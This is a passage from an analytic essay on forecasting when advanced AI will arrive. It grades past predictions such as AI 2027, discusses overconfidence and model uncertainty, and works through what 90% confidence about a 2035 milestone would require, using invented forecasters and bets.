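Another group shows that underestimating AI wasn't inevitable. For the AI Digest's 2025 survey, 421 people forecast that year's progress. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

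| Measure at the end of 2025 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

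Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores but differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it included many dated numbers. Its makers grade it by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a score was predicted to rise ten points in six months but took nine, progress was at two thirds of the predicted pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the predicted pace in February. Their estimate was 75% in July and ranged from 70% to 90% in August, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

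Some of the scenario's predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with a predicted $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, reached only 74.5%. The scenario also predicted that China would have merged its main AI projects by mid-2026, and there is no sign that it has.

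In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought mid-2028 to mid-2030 more likely because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

This is a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. However, the people who wrote it also graded it, and so far they have graded only the part that mostly extends existing trends. The most disputed part, in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, begins in 2027.

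### Forecasts that were too early

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than they were within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has since said he meant only the analysis of images and was wrong about the timing. Radiologists also choose scans, advise other doctors and take responsibility for diagnoses.

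Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened its first small robotaxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Ford promised in 2016 to have driverless taxis in service by 2021, but shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. These forecasts were wrong about the date but not about whether driverless taxis were possible, since Waymo has offered the public rides without a driver since 2020.

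Musk's more recent prediction, that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025, also failed. In October 2025, the best AI could do almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Why test scores and real-world effects differ

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as technology companies' share prices, though that could be chance. Some of these measures are weak indicators of AI's real effects. For example, some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that few people use for AI.

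Most benchmarks consist of the checkable tasks that suit AI training best. Once a benchmark becomes well known, several companies compete to beat it.

To replace a worker, AI has to do the whole job, including the parts no test covers. It also has to be far more reliable than a good demonstration requires. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles seems impressive on a test drive, but someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would have to take over about 13 times. Customers, insurers and regulators also have to accept the AI.

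Delays like these also happen outside AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

Recent forecasts have, however, underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. In 2026, superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in annualised revenue by December, but the figure was already $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The forecasts that predicted progress too early were mostly about AI replacing people entirely.

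Nobody knows which kind of error matters more for AGI. Like a benchmark score, AGI is about what AI can do, but it includes tasks that nobody knows how to test. Transformative AI depends on real-world effects, so forecasts of it are more likely to be too early, as the predictions about radiologists and driverless cars were.

### Overconfidence and distant dates

When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they are usually wrong far more than one time in ten. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker reported in 1992 that managers' 90% ranges typically missed about half the time. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected thousands of stock-market forecasts from American chief financial officers and found that the 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala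 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also found that experts were generally overconfident.

People can get better at forecasting if they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala point out that people predicting AGI get no such feedback. Superforecasters do get it, but mostly on questions that resolve within months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Both periods are much shorter than the more than 3,000 days left until the end of 2035.

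Asking an AI instead doesn't solve the problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how much worse they do on less conventional ones.

There is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead. Open Philanthropy looked for some and found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or didn't say how confident the forecaster was. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else that existed in 2000, would count.

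The best long-range data come from political forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. They also found that accuracy fell faster with time on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts. So expertise can be useful decades ahead, but only on some subjects. The questions were also about things that rarely change, so a forecaster could do well by predicting no change. That strategy would be much riskier for AI.

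No forecast of AGI's arrival has come true yet, so forecasters who claim to be well calibrated about it have to rely on their record with easier questions. That record doesn't help readers decide whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters on the resolved questions held much the same range of views about the risks of the coming century.

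## What 90% confidence about 2035 would require

Someone who is 90% confident that AI will reach a milestone by the end of 2035, or that it won't, allows a 10% chance of being wrong. That 10% has to cover every way that nine years of research, politics and accidents could prove the forecast wrong. Converting each forecast into a chance per year shows how demanding it is.

### The chance in each year

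If a milestone has the same chance p of arriving in each of the nine years from 2027 to 2035, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2035 is 1 − (1 − p)^9. In the last column of the table, the annual chance instead halves after 2030, as it might once companies can no longer expand their spending and chip supply so quickly.

| Chance of arrival by the end of 2035 | Annual chance, if constant | Annual chance, if it halves after 2030 |
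|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 31% to 2030, then 15% |
| 50% | 7% | 10% to 2030, then 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 1.6% to 2030, then 0.8% |

If the annual chance of transformative AI is constant and between 1.2% and 23%, we can't be 90% confident either that it will arrive by the end of 2035 or that it won't. For example, a 5% annual chance, which many people would call low, adds up to 37% by then.

If the annual chance of the milestone arriving halves after 2030, a person who is 90% confident that it will arrive by 2035 must already be 77% confident that it will arrive by the end of 2030. If it has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in the next five years is only 57% under the same assumptions.

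Expecting superintelligence very soon doesn't by itself imply 90% confidence that it will arrive by 2035. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If the chance stayed at one in three every year, the total by the end of 2035 would be 97%. But if two years passed without superintelligence, Christiano would probably suspect a mistake in the argument. If the annual chance then fell to 5% for the remaining seven years, the total, as seen from today, would be 69%. To justify 90% confidence, people who expect AGI very soon therefore also need to argue that it would still arrive by 2035 if they are wrong about the next few years.

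### Doubt about one's own model

Forecasters usually get their annual chances from some model of how AI progresses, whether it is a computer simulation or just a line of reasoning. To allow for the possibility that the model is wrong, they can average its answer with the answers of the alternatives:

P(claim) = w × P(claim if the favoured model is right) + (1 − w) × P(claim if an alternative is right)

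Here w is the weight on the favoured model. If that model gives 95% and the alternatives give 50%, w has to be at least 0.40/0.45, or about 89%, for the average to reach 90%. The table applies equally to the claim that a milestone will arrive by 2035 and the claim that it won't.

| Favoured model's probability for the claim | Alternatives' probability for the claim | Trust needed in the favoured model |
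|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 80% |
| 95% | 50% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 80% |

The third row describes someone who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2035 but knows of a fast model that gives it a 95% chance. If every other model gives AGI a 5% chance, this person can be 90% confident that it won't arrive by 2035 only by giving the fast model a weight of at most about 6%. That means being about 94% sure that the fast model is wrong.

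It is hard to trust any model of AI progress that much, partly because reasonable assumptions can lead from the same measurement to very different results. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Discoveries have also become harder to make, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, described earlier, gives a speedup of only 3.5 times when applied directly to the same doubling.

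In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project lowered the forecasts from a model he had helped develop. He reduced the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, and by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He suspected that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might hold back automated coding even after its technical skill was good enough, and he wanted to allow for problems nobody had thought of. He also had reasons to expect an earlier date, such as higher investment than the model assumed, but they didn't outweigh his doubts.

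Halstead's cut is equivalent to giving the model 75% weight and an alternative 25%, where the alternative has a 30% chance of arrival by January 2030 and a 50% chance by January 2035. The cut lowers the average annual chance between those dates from about 20% to 13%, and moves the date by which he is 90% confident of arrival from about 2035 to 2050.

His colleague Eli Lifland had earlier made a similar correction. The model published with *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he distrusted the model. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 was closer to the truth.

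Three months later, METR's report led Halstead, Lifland and their colleagues to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, in 2027. Halstead's August figures are therefore out of date. He had expected unknown problems to cause delays, but the next big piece of news made him expect AI sooner. Doubt about a model is a reason to give more weight to the alternatives, which may give earlier dates as well as later ones.

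### Ord's case for wide distributions

Toby Ord argues in a Forethought essay that nobody should be confident about when transformative AI will arrive, because intelligent, well-informed people disagree about it. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly. Ord says that among equals, the other person sees it more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

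Suppose three forecasters put the probability of AGI by 2035 at 95%, 50% and 20%, and you have no idea which is right. The average is 55%. To reach 90%, you would have to trust the first forecaster almost completely.

Ord also observes that the experts' own forecasts span wide ranges of dates. In early 2026, even Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, had an 80% interval for top-expert-level AI that ran from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

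Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years. These figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by the end of 2035. Ord's argument is therefore evidence against being 90% confident that transformative AI will arrive by 2035, or that it won't, because his interval starts before that date and ends decades after it.

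One reply is that the people who disagree are not equally well informed. In early November, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, while staff at the AI companies had been describing much larger effects. If METR's estimate is right, insiders knew something that a careful outsider didn't, and taking a simple average of their views would have been a mistake.

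But better information explains only some of the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, read the same evidence and use the same model. When one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters listed the reasons for their different Automated Coder dates, the biggest one outside the model's settings was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that extending the recent progress of coding agents led to 2027 or 2028, while his colleague's intuition was that it would take longer. An outsider has no good way to tell whose intuition is better.

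One reader of Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and said that deferring to other experts barely changed these estimates. The reader also preferred to publish forecasts that included little deference. If forecasters all move their published estimates towards each other's, the estimates will converge even if nobody has learned anything.

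Another reply is that new evidence can justify a narrower range. Ord wrote his essay months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Kokotajlo forecast he discusses gave top-expert-level AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. By November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at 35% to 65%. A revision of this size is reasonable in principle, since a wide distribution should narrow as people learn more.

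It is less clear whether METR's report on how much AI speeds up AI research justifies people changing their minds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that they are doing so too quickly. People who predict later dates mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that matches top experts in every field. That step may require data that companies can't collect quickly. The report contains no evidence about it, so Tadepalli thinks someone who doubted the step before should doubt it just as much now.

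More data can also make a forecast less certain. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project said that a year of new data should on average reduce uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but could easily increase it. If progress turns out slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over many more years.

A forecaster can be very unsure about the date and still think arrival by 2035 is likely. In Halstead's August forecast, the 80% interval for an Automated Coder spanned 23 years, from January 2027 to January 2050, yet he gave it an 80% chance of arriving by January 2035. Most of the uncertainty came from a small chance of a very long delay.

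That works for 80% confidence but is harder at 90%. Someone who is 90% confident of arrival by the end of 2035 must have an 80% interval that ends by then, so the interval can be at most nine years long. The remaining 10% of the probability can still be spread over centuries. Ord's evidence about other forecasters is relevant because such a person has to be much more certain than nearly all of them were when he wrote.

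### How to test a 90% claim

A forecaster can look for weaknesses in a 90% claim with the following steps:

1. Fix the milestone and the deadline.
2. List the ways the claim could turn out false, and divide the 10% among them.
3. Remove each kind of evidence in turn and see how far the number falls.
4. Check whether the sources are independent.
5. Drop the assumption that nobody slows AI down.
6. Write down what would change the number.
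7. Offer a bet.

Suppose Dana, an invented forecaster, read the November forecasts and is now 90% confident that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035.

She first has to choose a definition of AGI, and she picks top-expert-level AI, as the AI Futures Project defines it. A writer at Redwood Research did something similar with Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. He or she made the prediction precise enough to be proved false, then gave it a chance of about 6%.

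*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three predictions that people often make together: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. For all three to come true by 2035 with 90% probability, each would need a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it. A sceptic could give each of them 46% and be 90% confident that they won't all come true. This comparison exaggerates the sceptic's advantage, because AI could transform the world without being superintelligent.

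Dana then divides her 10%. The forecasts she relies on assume no deliberate slowdown, so she leaves that out for now.

| Why top-expert-level AI might not exist by the end of 2035 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Research slows down before AI can take it over | 4% |
| Automated researchers can't teach AI the skills that tests don't measure | 3% |
| A war or financial crash costs the field many years | 1% |
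| Something Dana hasn't thought of | 2% |

Each of Dana's entries looks reasonable but is hard to defend. The 3% requires her to be nearly certain about the step that Tadepalli says METR's report doesn't address. The 2% means she sees only a one-in-fifty chance that an unforeseen problem will prevent AGI. Halstead lowered his model's figure for an easier milestone by ten percentage points, mainly because of such doubts. If Dana raised these two entries to 6% each, her confidence would fall to 83%.

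To see how much depends on each kind of evidence, she writes down how strongly it favours arrival by 2035. She starts from the 11% that Laplace's rule gives. She thinks the growth in measured capabilities is six times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. She gives a factor of four to the finding that AI already speeds up research, and a factor of three to the opinions of well-informed forecasters. Together these multiply to 72, just enough to bring her to 90%.

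| Evidence removed | Factor | Dana's probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in measured capabilities | 6 | 60% |
| AI speeding up AI research | 4 | 69% |
| Opinions of forecasters | 3 | 75% |

The claim fails if Dana removes any one of the three factors. There is good reason to doubt the first, since Naam found that agents at OpenAI and Google can reliably do only much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. The second depends heavily on material that outsiders can't see, and METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. The claim also fails if Dana starts from Davidson's central prior of 2.4%, because the same three factors would then bring her to only 64%.

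By multiplying the factors, Dana has also assumed that the three kinds of evidence are independent. Many of the forecasters changed their minds because of METR's report, which she has already counted. They also know one another well. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Once Dana has allowed for METR's report, the forecasters' opinions add much less evidence, so she halves their factor to 1.5, which lowers her probability to 82%.

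Next, she drops the assumption that nobody slows AI down. In autumn 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Dana guesses there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, and a 60% chance that AGI would still arrive by 2035 if one happened. Her overall probability becomes 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.60, or about 76%.

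All these inputs are guesses, and someone with stronger evidence, or more confidence in the evidence, could still be above 90%. But Dana had to make every doubtful choice in her own favour to reach her original number.

Omar, another invented forecaster, is 90% confident that top-expert-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2035. Starting from the 2.4% prior, he can stay that confident only if the evidence favours arrival by no more than about 4.5 to 1. He stays within that limit by ignoring METR's time horizons, because real work at OpenAI lags so far behind them. But if real-world horizons are growing at a similar rate from a lower starting point, the lag is a delay of only a few years. If the trend then favoured arrival by 3 to 1, the total would become 13.5 to 1, and his probability of arrival would rise from 10% to 25%. His confidence therefore depends on the gap between tests and real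 work staying wide for years.

Dropping the no-slowdown assumption only helps Omar. He has more trouble with the independence of his evidence. He might cite slow economic growth, low interest rates and the opinions of economists as separate reasons for doubt, but they overlap because economists and investors look at the same growth figures.

### What would change the number

Dana and Omar should each be able to name observations that would change their minds. Dana might say that she will drop below 70% if no company has a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2029 and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are growing at their old rate again. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should reconsider if AI completes, on its own, software projects lasting several weeks, or if it has largely automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimates of how much of its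 research Claude leads suggest that the second could happen fairly soon.

Consistency also limits how much a forecaster can expect to change their mind. If Dana is 90% confident and her claim turns out false, her confidence has to pass 50% on its way to zero. But if her 50% is well calibrated, she will be right in half the cases where her confidence falls that low. Her confidence should therefore fall to 50% about twice as often as she is wrong, or 20% of the time. If Dana or Omar sees a one-in-three chance of being undecided within the next few years, that person isn't really 90% confident now.

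Many people who think about timelines change their minds too much to pass this test. Abram Demski said in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that, over the previous few years, his median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence had been either less than ten years or several decades away, depending on whom he had talked to last. In spring 2026, Greenblatt raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, and wrote on Redwood Research's blog that his guesses were "pretty reflectively unstable". Another forecaster, commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update, first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected this after checking his numbers and said that his views weren't very stable either.

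They deserve credit for admitting this, and none of them claimed 90% confidence about 2035. Someone who does claim it could write down a new estimate once a week for two months without looking at the earlier ones. If half the estimates are 95% and half are 70%, the average of about 83% summarizes what the person believes better than the 95% from a confident day.

### What bets can reveal

A person who is 90% confident should be willing to risk up to $9 to win $1. Betting at those odds makes exaggeration costly and requires both sides to agree on exactly what they are predicting. But an ordinary bet on 2035 is a poor deal even for someone who is right. If Omar set aside $9 until 2036 and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on it, he would give up about $5 in returns for the chance to win $1, so he might refuse the bet however confident he was.

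Another problem for Dana is that if she wins, she gets paid in a world where AI can do nearly all expert work. By then she may be so rich that the money hardly matters, or AI may have killed everyone, so she should want her money now.

They can solve both problems by making the bet work like a loan. Omar pays Dana $100 today. If top-expert-level AI exists by the end of 2035, she keeps the money, and if it doesn't, she pays him back a larger amount. If they are each 90% confident in opposite outcomes and savings earn 5% a year, both expect to gain from any repayment between $172 and about $1,550, so they should find it easy to agree on terms.

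The repayment they agree on shows the minimum confidence each of them must have. If Dana agrees to repay $500, the bet makes sense for her if she gives arrival at least a 69% chance. To show 90% confidence, she would have to promise about $1,550. Omar would gain on average from a $500 repayment if he gave non-arrival a chance of only 31%. To show 90% confidence, he would have to accept a repayment as low as $172.

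Even then, outsiders should be careful about what they infer. Dana may simply want a loan, and $500 in nine years for $100 now is an interest rate of almost 20% a year. Omar might turn down a good bet because he doesn't trust that she will still have the money in 2036. Either of them might also accept bad odds on a small sum for the publicity.

It is also easy to bet on something other than the forecast in dispute. After Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, a reader offered him three-to-one odds that employment in knowledge work would not be collapsing by the end of that year. But Alexander's forecast was about what AI would be able to do. He gave a separate 25% chance that the gap between ability and use would be less than three years. Together, the two estimates imply only about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs by around 2030, so fair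 odds would be about 15 to 1 even if the bet ran three years longer. Other readers couldn't agree on what counted as knowledge work, or whether AI that could do 90% of it would reduce employment at all.

Bets on nearer milestones avoid the long wait. Dana and Omar could bet on whether a Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2028, or on the next two years of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But they may expect much the same results and disagree only about what would follow, in which case they have nothing to bet on yet. Dana could also lose the 2028 bet and still be right about 2035.
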